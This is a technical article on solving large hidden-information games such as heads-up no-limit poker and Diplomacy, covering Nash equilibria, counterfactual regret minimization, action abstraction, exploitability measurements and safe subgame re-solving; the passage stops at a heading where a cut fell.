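# Solving large hidden-information games with restricted subgames: Libratus, Modicum and the limits of their guarantees

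## Why are large hidden-information games solved in reduced form?

A hidden-information game is one in which at least one player does not know everything that has happened so far. Game theorists call these imperfect-information games, in contrast to chess, Go and checkers, where both players see the whole position. Auctions, negotiations and computer security also involve hidden information, but most of the research has used poker, because its rules are exact and its hidden information, the opponent's cards, is easy to describe. The standard test is two-player ("heads-up") no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four betting rounds. On their turn, a player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by almost any whole number of chips, up to everything they have left.

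The program Libratus beat four leading professionals at this game in 2017, and a year later Modicum, running on a four-core processor, defeated earlier champion programs. Both programs solved smaller games instead of solving the full game, which means computing a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. A single poker decision is enough to introduce the few ideas from game theory that explain what a player gains and risks by this substitution.

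### One decision in poker

Suppose two players have reached the last betting round with $1,000 in the pot. The first player, the bettor, is equally likely to hold a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose. The bettor may bet $1,000 or check, which means declining to bet. If the bettor checks, both players show their cards and the player with the better hand wins the pot. If the bettor bets, the second player, the caller, must match the bet or fold.

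A game tree represents this as a branching diagram in which each node is a position and each branch is an action or a deal of the cards. The caller who faces a bet may be at either of two nodes, one where the bettor has the winning hand and one where the bettor is bluffing, and cannot tell which. These two nodes form an information set, the set of all positions that a player cannot tell apart at a given moment. In a real hand, the caller would see seven cards at this point, leaving 990 possible pairs for the opponent, so the information set would hold 990 positions. A strategy gives a probability for each action at each of a player's information sets. In the two-node example, the caller's strategy is a single number, the probability of calling, which must be the same at both nodes.

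If the caller always folds, the bettor's best response (the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opposing strategy) is to bet every time, which takes the whole $1,000 pot. If the caller always calls, the best response is to bet only the winning hand, which earns $2,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1,000. The caller does better by calling half the time. A bluff then wins $1,000 as often as it loses $1,000, so the bettor gains nothing by adding or dropping bluffs, and the bettor's average falls to $750. The bettor's matching solution is to bet every winning hand and half of the losing ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, so calling, which wins $2,000 against a bluff and loses $1,000 otherwise, earns the caller exactly as much as folding.

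These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The caller's share of the pot at equilibrium is $250 on average. A caller who always folds, or always calls, gets nothing against a best response, and the missing $250 is that strategy's exploitability: in a two-player zero-sum game, how much more a strategy loses to a best response than an equilibrium strategy would. (Zero-sum means that one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the two shares add up to the pot instead of to zero, which changes nothing in the reasoning.)

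The example also shows why bluffing is hard to analyse one move at a time. In *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, the paper that presented Libratus, Brown and Sandholm (2017) observe that the value of an action depends on how likely a player is to take it. Bluffing is profitable if a player does it rarely, but ruinous if they do it constantly. An optimal chess player never needs to randomise, but in the poker hand above, a player who calls predictably gives money away.

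### Why equilibrium is the target

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee is useful because nobody knows the opponent's strategy in advance. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, explains it using the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem implies that, in these games, looking for the strategy that does best against the worst possible opponent gives the same answer as looking for an equilibrium. A player who did know the opponent's habits would do better to exploit them. Against the caller who always folds, the equilibrium bettor earns $750, while constant bluffing would earn $1,000.

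A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all give a player the same expected result (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019, *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*). If the two players choose strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium together, so a program need not guess which equilibrium its opponent is playing. These guarantees no longer hold with three or more players.

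The strongest specialised poker programs still aim for equilibrium play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) offers a public test opponent that approximates an equilibrium and does not adapt to whoever it is playing. Taking an action that is bad even against perfect play loses chips to such an opponent immediately, but mixing sound actions in the wrong proportions, as the caller who always folds does, loses chips only to an opponent who sets out to exploit the mistake. A program can therefore get excellent results against a fixed opponent and still be highly exploitable. In limit hold'em, for example, where researchers can calculate exploitability, leading programs beat one another by tiny margins although some were far more exploitable than others.

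Both measures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand), the unit used in *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on another strong poker program of the period. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Players more often use big blinds per hundred hands, and one big blind per hundred hands equals 10 mbb per hand. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at about 50 mbb per hand, and a program that folded whenever it could lost about 646 mbb per hand to their test opponent. With a big blind of $100, the caller's $250 error above is 2,500 mbb, but only in the hands where that situation arises. How much it adds to the exploitability of the whole strategy depends on how often a hostile opponent can steer play into that situation.

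### Computing an equilibrium, and where it stops being possible

Most programs in this field find their equilibria with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a family of iterative algorithms that began with work by Zinkevich and colleagues in 2007. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) still describes CFR as dominant. The program plays against itself, starting from random play. On each iteration it calculates, for every action at every information set, how much more or less the player would have earned by always taking that action there instead of following the current strategy. It weights this difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would have let play reach that information set if the player had been trying to reach it, which is the "counterfactual" part. The running total of these weighted differences is the action's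 regret. On the next iteration the program picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so regrets of 30, 10 and −20 give probabilities of three quarters, one quarter and zero. In the betting example, heavy bluffing builds up the opponent's regret for not calling, and the extra calling that follows builds up regret for having bluffed. The two strategies may keep shifting in response to each other, but their averages over all iterations settle down and, in two-player zero-sum games, approach an equilibrium. The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many iterations.

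CFR has to visit the game tree, and a standard version stores two numbers for every action at every information set, one for the regret and one for the average strategy. The size of a game therefore affects whether CFR is practical. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the information sets exactly. The table gives the counts for limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, and for two versions of the no-limit game. The merged column counts deals as one if they differ only in how the suits are named. A yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

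| Heads-up game | Information sets | After merging equivalent deals | Memory for standard CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit, blinds $1 and $2, stacks of $400 | 1.4 × 10^48 | 6.0 × 10^46 | 2.4 × 10^24 yottabytes |
| No-limit, blinds $50 and $100, stacks of $20,000 | 6.4 × 10^161 | 2.8 × 10^160 | 1.1 × 10^138 yottabytes |

In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em, using a faster variant of CFR and heavy compression that reduced the storage to about 11 terabytes. The game counts as "essentially" solved because the strategy's exploitability was just under 1 mbb per hand, so low that a perfect opponent playing twelve hours a day for seventy years could not reliably tell it from an exact solution.

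The last row of the table is the game that Libratus played and that Provost and colleagues still use. No improvement in hardware or compression will close a gap that large, because a program cannot traverse such a tree even once. The two no-limit games both have stacks of 200 big blinds and differ only in how finely a player can divide the chips, but that difference raises the count from 10^48 to 10^161. Much of the larger game consists of distinctions that Johanson thinks a player would gain little by drawing, such as between a bet of $101 and one of $99. But the coarser game is also far too large to solve in full, so merging near-identical bets is not enough on its own.

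### Why a program cannot simply analyse the position in front of it

Chess has about 10^47 positions by the estimate Johanson quotes, and nobody has solved it. Programs still play it far better than any human because they do not need a strategy for the whole game. A chess program starts from the current position and examines what can follow. The best move does not depend on how the players reached that position or on the positions they might have reached instead. In checkers, researchers used this independence to solve the entire game, one part at a time.

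When information is hidden, one part of a game can't be solved independently of the rest. The caller facing a $1,000 bet has to judge how often it is a bluff, and that depends on what the bettor would have done with other cards, including those the bettor would have checked. Suppose the rules changed to give a small payment to a bettor who checks a losing hand. Nothing that can happen after a bet would change, but the caller should now call less often, because bluffing means giving up the payment and less frequent calls are enough to deter it. An analyst who studied only the part of the game tree after the bet could not discover this. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a small coin-guessing game to illustrate what they call the central challenge of the field, which is that the right strategy in one part of a game may depend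 on what the opponent could have gained in another part that play never reached.

A large poker game is too big to solve as a whole. Chess programs handle the same problem by analysing each position on its own, but this method is unsound in poker.

### Fewer actions, a smaller region, a shorter horizon

The oldest way to shrink a large game is to leave out actions. An action abstraction is a reduced game that keeps only some of the legal actions, such as bets of half the pot, the pot, and everything the player has. Programs often group similar hands too, treating a king-high flush and a queen-high flush as the same hand, which reduces the number of information sets without removing any actions. Solving the reduced game in advance gives a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game. Even with faster algorithms, Li and Huang still consider action abstraction necessary in heads-up no-limit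 hold'em. Its weakness is the off-tree action, a legal action by the opponent that the reduced game left out. For example, a blueprint built on bets of $100 and $200 has no reply to a bet of $150.

A program can also concentrate on one part of the game. Before the first three shared cards are dealt, a player may have to prepare for any of 19,600 combinations, but afterwards only one is still possible. The program can then sensibly spend its computing time on a subgame, a part of the game that splits no information set, usually everything after a given public sequence of events (in poker, bets and shared cards). It keeps the blueprint for the rest of the game and works out a finer strategy for the subgame, with more bet sizes and no grouping of hands. Because different parts of the game depend on each other, a new strategy that looks better inside the subgame can leave the player worse off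 overall if it gives the opponent a reason to arrive there with different cards.

Early in a hand, even the remaining region is enormous because it runs to the end of the game. Libratus therefore relied on a very detailed blueprint in the first betting rounds, which required millions of core hours and terabytes of memory according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018). Modicum, the program introduced in that paper, instead sets a depth limit, where the calculation stops and estimated values stand in for the rest of the game. Chess programs have done this since the 1950s with a single number for each position. In a hidden-information game, one number per position is not enough to recover an equilibrium, even if every number is exactly right, because a position's value depends on what the players believe about each other's cards and on how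 the opponent would adapt.

Current programs combine all of these. The solver that Li and Huang describe uses a fixed menu of bets, starts from the current point in the hand, and stops at a depth limit, where a neural network supplies the values. The remaining tree has more than a billion positions. After the first shared cards have appeared, a desktop machine can run one iteration of CFR over that tree in about a twentieth of a second, which allows hundreds of iterations in the several seconds a player has to decide.

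CFR's convergence guarantee applies to the game on which the algorithm runs. More iterations bring the program closer to an equilibrium of the reduced game but don't narrow the difference between that game and the real one. A strategy can therefore be almost unexploitable in the reduced game and badly exploitable in the real one. This depends a good deal on whether the restriction is in the real game's rules or only in the program's model. The rules of limit hold'em restrict bet sizes for both players, so a solution of the restricted game is a solution of the game they are playing. An action abstraction of no-limit hold'em may contain just as few bet sizes, but it exists only in the program's model, so the opponent can still bet an amount the abstraction omits, such as $150.

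## What is lost when actions are left out?

The difference between a restriction in the rules and one in a program's model also arises outside poker. Brown and colleagues give the example of an auction that allows any whole-dollar bid up to $10,000, in which a bidder's software considers only multiples of $100. A rival can still bid $5,050, because the restriction exists only in the software's model. The rival could not do so if the auctioneer accepted only multiples of $100.

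Leaving out some of a player's own actions may worsen the player's results, but any worst-case guarantee from the calculation still holds, because the player can choose never to take those actions. For example, nobody can make software bid $5,050 if it is restricted to round hundreds. Leaving out the opponent's actions can make the worst case look better than it is, because the opponent can still take them.

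### Rock-Paper-Scissors with a move missing

Both effects appear in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, a game small enough to solve by hand. Brown and colleagues introduced it to explain why a search cannot simply stop early. The usual rules apply, except that a win is worth 2 points instead of 1 when either player chooses Scissors. The table gives the player's score, and the opponent's score is the negative of that.

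| Player's move | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

At equilibrium both players choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. Every reply to this mixture averages 0 points. An opponent who always plays Rock, for instance, loses 1 point in 40% of rounds and wins 2 points in 20%.

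If the player's model leaves out Scissors as a move for the opponent, the player has no reason to play Rock, because Paper does better against both remaining moves. If the player chooses Scissors with probability s and Paper otherwise, the average score is 1 − 3s against Rock and 2s against Paper. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at s = 0.2. The solution is therefore to play Paper 80% of the time and Scissors 20%, with a computed guarantee of +0.4 points per round. This guarantee holds only if the rules also forbid the opponent to play Scissors. Otherwise, the opponent can play Scissors every round, beat Paper 80% of the time, and win an average of 1.6 points per round.

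Suppose instead that the player gives up Scissors while the model leaves the opponent all three moves. A player who chooses Rock with probability r and Paper otherwise averages 1 − r against Rock, −r against Paper and 4r − 2 against Scissors. The opponent does better with Paper than with Rock, so only the last two results matter. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at r = 0.4. The solution is therefore Rock 40% and Paper 60%, with a computed guarantee of −0.4. This is worse than the 0 that the full game offers, but it is correct, since no opponent can win more than 0.4 per round on average.

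The same holds in any two-player zero-sum game. Write u(x, y) for the player's average result when the player uses strategy x and the opponent uses y. Let X and Y be the full sets of strategies, X′ and Y′ the restricted sets, and v the value of the full game. Then

max over x in X′ of min over y in Y of u(x, y) ≤ v ≤ max over x in X of min over y in Y′ of u(x, y).

The left-hand side limits the player's strategies, which can only lower the result, and the right-hand side limits the opponent's, which can only raise it. The player can guarantee the left-hand number because the minimum covers everything the opponent can do.

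A reduced game can have the same value as the full game and still produce a terrible strategy. If neither player can choose Scissors, Paper is the better move for both, so both always play it and the computed value is 0, which is also the value of the full game. But in the full game, always playing Paper loses 2 points per round to Scissors, the most any strategy can lose.

### When a finer model gives a worse strategy

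One obvious remedy is to put some of the missing actions back, though this doesn't always help. Poker researchers in the 2000s put more back every year as their algorithms improved, and the team that solved the largest reduced game generally won the annual computer competition. But *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that a larger reduced game can also produce a more exploitable strategy.

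Giving a player more actions to consider can make its strategy easier to exploit, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors+. If the model leaves out the opponent's Scissors and the player considers only Rock, the player always plays Rock and can lose at most 1 point per round. Once the player can also consider Paper, it switches to Paper completely, because Paper does better than Rock against everything the modelled opponent can do. A real opponent can then play Scissors and win 2 points per round. According to Waugh and colleagues, extra options encourage a player to exploit limits that exist only in the model.

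Giving the modelled opponent more moves can also make the worst case worse. If the opponent is modelled as always playing Scissors, the solution is again Rock, which loses at most 1 point per round. If Paper is added to the opponent's moves, the solution becomes Rock 40% of the time and Scissors 60%. This mixture loses 1.2 points per round on average to Rock, the one move still missing from the model.

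Waugh and colleagues prove that refining the model by adding to the player's own options can never raise exploitability if the model leaves the opponent's side of the game complete. The solution then maximises the player's worst-case payoff in the full game, and extra options cannot lower that maximum. But leaving the opponent's side complete usually makes the calculation too large again, so the theorem gives little help with full-sized poker.

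The researchers measured these effects in no-limit Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards. Their version had 12 chips per player and 12 possible bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in. They removed bet sizes from one side or both, solved the reduced model, and calculated exactly how much the first player's strategy could lose in the full game. When the opponent made a bet missing from the model, the strategy treated it as one of the bets in the model. The table shows the exploitability in thousandths of a chip per hand.

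| Bet sizes kept | Only the player's bets reduced | Only the opponent's bets reduced | Both reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 0.4 | 103.2 | 94.0 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 2.8 | 193.7 | 185.4 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 0.4 | 276.1 | 255.4 |
| Pot, all-in | 2.8 | 390.4 | 373.3 |
| All-in | 5.7 | 247.7 | 238.0 |

A player who could bet only all-in gave up less than 6 thousandths of a chip, but leaving out the same bets on the opponent's side led to a loss more than forty times as large. The pathology appears in the last two rows, where allowing pot-sized bets as well as all-in bets made the strategy considerably worse whenever the opponent's side was reduced. In every row, the player did slightly better with both sides reduced than with only the opponent's side reduced.

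These effects were measured in a tiny game, and their sizes may not hold in larger ones. With only 12 chips, a wide choice of bets may offer little gain, and some of the damage comes from how the strategy interprets unfamiliar bets. Still, Waugh and colleagues did not design the game or its reductions to produce these pathologies, and they used the same kinds of reduction as the competition programs did.

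A reduced game may also have many equilibria that are equally good within it but perform very differently in the full game. In one experiment with grouped cards, the equilibrium the solver happened to return had an exploitability of 345.7 in the full game, while the best equilibrium of the same reduced game had 232.9. Finding the best one takes about as much work as solving a game in which the opponent is unrestricted, so it is infeasible in large games.

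### How much competition programs could lose

Nobody can calculate a true best response to a strategy for full no-limit hold'em. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) instead used local best response, a substitute that takes little computation. It plays hands against a program whose strategy it can consult, and its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The bound is valid because local best response follows the rules of the game, so it cannot win more on average than a true best response would.

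It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 private hands the program might hold. After each action by the program, it looks up how likely the program was to take that action with each hand, and adjusts the probabilities by Bayes' rule. When its own turn comes, it considers a list of possible bets and assumes that, unless the program folds immediately, nobody will bet again. The estimated worth of a bet b is

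f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + b) − (1 − w)·(c + b)],

where P is the pot, c the amount needed to call, f the probability that the program folds, and w the chance of winning against the hands with which it does not fold. With $100 in the pot and nothing to call, a $100 bet that makes the program fold half the time and wins 40% of the remaining hands is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100) = $60. Local best response picks the most valuable action, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

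Local best response is greedy because it looks only one action ahead, as Lisý and Bowling demonstrate with a program that always calls. The perfect reply to that program is to wait until all the cards are dealt and then bet everything with any hand that is more likely to win than lose, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand with stacks of 200. Local best response earned only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. When it had to check and call through the first two betting rounds, it earned 49. The table gives its winnings, in mbb per hand, against four competition programs and a fifth program that the researchers tested to isolate the effect of missing bets.

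| Options for local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Program without card grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Folding every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, the average of the two forced bets. All four competition programs could lose at least four times as much to an opponent that exploited their weaknesses, although the three best entrants of 2016 finished within 24 mbb of one another in their matches. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four but had lost to Slumbot.

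The losses in the second row come mostly from grouping different hands together, rather than from leaving out bets. Such programs almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets, so an opponent who sticks to them stays inside the reduced game. The third row brings in unfamiliar bets, which add much less to the losses. Against Hyperborean 2014, bets from outside the program's own list added nothing.

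The fifth program gives cleaner evidence because it distinguished every hand. Its model contained only folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, and it played with stacks of 100 big blinds. Against opponents limited to those actions, its true exploitability was 90 mbb per hand. When local best response could use other bet sizes, the program lost at least 2,403 mbb per hand. Randomising how it matched these bets to the ones in its model reduced the loss only to 1,981. The strategy was close to equilibrium in the reduced game, but in the full game it lost more than it would have by folding every hand. The difference came from the bets missing from the model and the program's crude rule for responding to them.

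The competition programs in the table date from 2013 to 2016 and looked up their decisions in a strategy computed beforehand. From 2017, the strongest programs computed a new response during play when an opponent made an unexpected bet. But Slumbot, which won the 2018 competition, is still a common test opponent, and it still seems to do worse against unfamiliar bet sizes. In *Efficient Online Pruning and Abstraction for Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, Li and Huang (2025) report beating Slumbot by 96 mbb per hand using their program's usual bets. They won by 187 after changing the program's bets to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 times the pot, sizes they chose because Slumbot's blueprint was not designed for them. The margins of error are 43 and 66, so chance could account for part of the increase.

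### Choosing the actions by hand

Brown and Sandholm observed in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (2015) that choosing which actions to keep is circular, because it is hard to know which actions matter without solving the game, and a large game must be reduced before it can be solved. Kroer and Sandholm noted in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* that modellers usually handled continuous ranges of actions by rule of thumb, with no bound on the resulting error. Their paper set out to supply such bounds.

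The rule of thumb in poker is to consider a few bet sizes, set as fractions or multiples of the pot, and to allow more of them for the next decision than for distant ones. The replica of DeepStack that Li and Huang built for comparison is typical. For the next two actions in a hand, it considers raises of a quarter, half, one and two times the pot. For the third it considers half and one times the pot, and after that only three quarters. It can always go all-in. The choice of sizes affects results. According to *RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024), the original DeepStack gained 96 mbb per hand in tests when it could raise half or twice the pot in addition to the pot itself.

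Some solvers still use hand-picked bets, including the fast one that Li and Huang described in May 2026. Unfamiliar games are harder to reduce, because most of what researchers know about reducing games is specific to poker. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) tried a more general approach, treating each action (or card dealt) as a word and records of play as text. Language software then assigns each action a list of numbers, with similar lists for actions that occur in similar contexts, and an algorithm groups actions whose lists are close together. The resulting reductions worked, but specialised methods did better in the games they were designed for.

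### Learning which bets to consider

RL-CFR chooses bet sizes by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. At each public situation (the shared cards and the betting so far), a small neural network proposes up to three raises of between zero and five times the pot. Folding, calling and going all-in are always available. CFR then solves the resulting reduced game as usual to calculate how often to take each action.

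During training, the program solves each situation twice, once with the proposed raises and once with the standard half-pot, pot and double-pot raises. The reward is the difference between the two computed values for the player about to act. Both calculations build on ReBeL, a 2020 method that combines CFR with neural networks trained by self-play.

Across 600,000 hands, RL-CFR beat a replica of ReBeL, which used the standard raises, by 64 mbb per hand, with an error margin of 11. It beat Slumbot by 84 mbb per hand, while the replica beat Slumbot by 18. A well-chosen short list of raises also did better than a longer one. RL-CFR beat a version with six fixed sizes by 23 mbb per hand and took about two thirds as long.

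These results show that the choice of bets matters even among sensible options, but they are weaker evidence of how the program would fare against a determined exploiter. In the match with the ReBeL replica, each side knew the other's strategy, so neither faced a bet missing from its calculation. Slumbot did face such bets, and some of the margin against it may come from the weakness that Li and Huang exploited in 2025. Li and colleagues also measured exploitability in the last betting round and found only a small improvement, from 20 mbb per hand to 17. The reward is computed inside a reduced game that also limits the opponent's later raises to a short list, so in theory a bet could score well only because the best reply to it is not on the list.

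### Deleting actions that look bad

A program can start from a longer list of actions and delete the poor ones, instead of choosing a few to keep. Li and Huang's 2025 method does this before CFR begins. Ten neural networks each estimate what a player would earn at equilibrium after every action at every information set. The highest of the ten estimates is the optimistic value and the lowest is the pessimistic value. The program deletes an action if its optimistic value, plus a small safety margin, is no higher than the pessimistic value of the best alternative and is also below the pessimistic value of the information set as a whole.

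Suppose the networks' estimates range from 0.30 to 0.42 times the pot for a call, and from 0.10 to 0.18 times the pot for a raise. The highest estimate for the raise is below the lowest estimate for the call, so the raise can be left out. If the estimates varied enough for the two ranges to overlap, both actions would stay.

In tests, the method removed 70% to 80% of the game tree. In the last betting round, with the same amount of CFR computation, the pruned program's strategy was about 1.4% as exploitable as the DeepStack replica's. Its lead in matches was largest when time was short. It beat the replica by 844 mbb per hand with little computation, and by 82 when both had a hundred times as much.

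The 2025 paper's argument for the method rests on assumptions and only limits the chance of an error, although Li and Huang's 2026 paper, which adopts the method, states that the 2025 paper proved it sound. The argument starts from the fact that in equilibrium a player never chooses an action worth strictly less than another available one. It then assumes that each network's estimate equals the exact equilibrium value plus a random error, and that the safety margin covers any inaccuracy in the solutions used for training. Under those assumptions, the chance of wrongly deleting one of n equally good actions is at most (n − 1) divided by the number of ways to choose 10 items from 30, which is about one in six million for six actions.

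The calculation treats the networks' errors as independent, but all ten were trained on the same solver's output, so a shared mistake would not show up as disagreement. The networks also do not receive the probabilities of each player's possible hands, even though the value of a position depends on them.

Even with exact values, deleting the opponent's bad actions can leave the player exploitable. Suppose the opponent can either play safe, for a result of 0, or attack. An attack loses 1 if the player is on guard and wins 2 if not, and staying on guard does not reduce the player's payoff. In an equilibrium where the player stays on guard, attacking is worse than playing safe, so the rule deletes it. In the reduced game, the player has no reason to stay on guard. A solver may therefore return a strategy that never does so, with a computed value of 0, and a real opponent can attack and win 2.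 Deleting the player's own bad actions does not carry this risk, but the method permanently deletes actions for both players.

Best-response pruning, an older technique that Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2017, lets CFR ignore a poorly performing action temporarily and return to it as the strategies change. They proved that, in zero-sum games, the process eventually prunes every action that is not part of a best response to some equilibrium. However, it requires extra computation, which Li and Huang consider too much for a program that has to decide within seconds, particularly if it also stops its search before the end of the game.

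### Proposing moves in Diplomacy

A researcher can list the possible bets in poker, but the board game Diplomacy has too many moves to list. Players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and everyone writes orders for all their units at the same time. A player may control up to 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each, which often gives more than 10^20 possible moves on a turn. Most of these moves are useless because orders tend to matter only in exact combinations. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position in which France is doing well except against two particular Austrian moves. The chance of finding either by random sampling is about one in a million.

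DORA learns the game by playing against itself. At each turn a policy network, which estimates how likely each move is in good play, proposes candidate moves for every player. DORA then calculates an approximate equilibrium of the game restricted to those candidates, using a second network to estimate the value of the positions they lead to. It trains the policy network to propose the moves that this equilibrium uses. If the policy network gives a good move a very low probability, the move may never become a candidate, and then DORA never learns that it is good.

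DORA finds such moves with a method borrowed from an algorithm called double oracle. The algorithm solves a game with a few moves per player, finds each player's best response among all the legal moves, adds any that improve on the current solution, and solves again. The best-response step shows whether an opponent could gain by playing a move that the restricted game left out. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+ with the opponent's Scissors missing, the first solution is Paper 80% and Scissors 20%. The opponent's best response is Scissors, so the algorithm adds it to the game, and the next solution is the true equilibrium.

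DORA cannot check every legal move, so it searches among variations on good ones. It takes one of a player's most likely moves, picks a place on the map, and tries new orders for the units around it. In two-player Diplomacy, with France against Austria, training with this step raised the program's Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, which corresponds to winning about 63% of the points against the version trained without it. When the extra moves were sampled uniformly at random instead, the rating reached only 956.

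The finished program scored 87% in 26 games against leading human players of the France–Austria version, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of games. This fell to 85.8% when DORA also searched for missing moves during play. The search was therefore finding useful moves that the policy network had overlooked, but most of the weakness remained. Some of it probably has another cause, since an opponent trained this way can also exploit a program that chooses the right moves in the wrong proportions.

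The next generation of Diplomacy programs mostly omitted the double-oracle step. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA needs this step to perform well because it starts from scratch, whereas the newer programs start from networks trained on human games. One variant uses the human-trained network to propose candidate moves throughout training, so it may never consider a strong move that people rarely play.

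## How can one part of a game be re-solved without weakening the whole strategy?

Besides choosing its list of actions more carefully, a program can re-solve the subgame that play has reached and keep the blueprint everywhere else. But opponents can change how they play before the subgame to exploit the new strategy inside it.

### The Coin Toss game

Brown and Sandholm explain the problem, and most of the known solutions, with a two-player game called Coin Toss, in which one player's winnings are the other's losses. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner may sell the coin, which brings in $0.50 if it landed heads and costs $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise the owner plays on, and the other player guesses how the coin landed. The owner loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The guesser may also forfeit, which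 pays the owner $1 and is never a good idea.

Let h and t be the probabilities that the guesser chooses heads and tails. Playing on is then worth 1 − 2h to the owner if the coin landed heads and 1 − 2t if it landed tails. Selling is worth +$0.50 after heads and −$0.50 after tails. In each case, the owner's best response is to choose the option that is worth more.

The guesser's optimal strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing on is then worth exactly as much as selling, whichever way the coin landed, and the owner averages zero. The guesser cannot do better, because the owner can average zero by always selling. (A later passage in Brown and Sandholm's paper prints the two probabilities the wrong way round. Guessing heads 75% of the time would let the owner average $0.50.) If the coin sold for a profit after landing tails instead of heads, the optimal probabilities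 would be reversed, because the payoffs for guessing are symmetric.

The guesser's optimal strategy holds the owner to an average of $0, so the exploitability of any guesser strategy is the average amount the owner wins with a best response. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the guesser starts with a poor blueprint that guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. Against it, playing on is worth $0 to the owner with heads and $0.50 with tails. The owner's best response is to sell with heads and play on with tails, for an average of $0.50. In the same blueprint, the owner plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The guesser wants a better strategy for the subgame that begins when the owner plays on.

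### Unsafe solving

The simplest approach is to assume that the owner has followed the blueprint so far, but here that makes the guesser easier to exploit than under the blueprint. If the assumption holds, 60% of the coins that reach the guesser landed heads, so the best strategy is to guess heads every time. An owner who departs from the blueprint can then sell every coin that landed heads and play every coin that landed tails, for an average of (0.50 + 1)/2 = $0.75.

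The danger remains even if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, in which the guesser uses the optimal 25–75 mixture and the owner plays on equally often with heads and tails. Heads and tails are then equally likely when the guesser acts, so every guess has the same expected result. A solver that assumed these odds might return "always heads", replacing a perfect strategy with one that concedes $0.75. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) gives a similar example in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where always playing Rock has the same expected result as any other strategy if the opponent is assumed to choose evenly.

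Researchers call this method unsafe solving. Poker programs used it for years because it is simple and often works well.

### Letting the opponent decline

Burch and colleagues assume nothing about the opponent's earlier choices. They turn the subgame into a gadget game, in which the opponent first decides whether to enter the subgame. An opponent who declines receives an alternative payoff equal to what a best response to the blueprint would earn in the subgame. In Coin Toss, the alternative payoffs are $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails.

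The gadget game starts with a random draw of heads or tails. Its probabilities depend only on chance and on the guesser's own earlier actions, so heads and tails are equally likely, whatever strategy the blueprint gives the owner. The owner sees the coin and then either takes the alternative payoff or enters the subgame. After solving this game, the guesser keeps the guessing strategy and discards the owner's part of the solution.

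An owner with heads will enter if playing is worth more than $0, and an owner with tails will enter if it is worth more than $0.50. Any strategy that guesses heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time prevents both and is a solution. Always guessing heads is not a solution, because an owner with tails would enter and win $1.

These solutions differ in quality in the full game. The blueprint is one of them, so the solver may return it unchanged, including the pointless forfeits, and still concede $0.50. Guessing heads and tails equally often is also a solution, and it concedes only $0.25, the least of any solution. Brown and Sandholm, who call this method Resolving, point out that its original purpose was to save memory. A program could store the alternative payoffs, discard the subgame strategy, and later rebuild one at least as good when needed.

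### Why the result is safe

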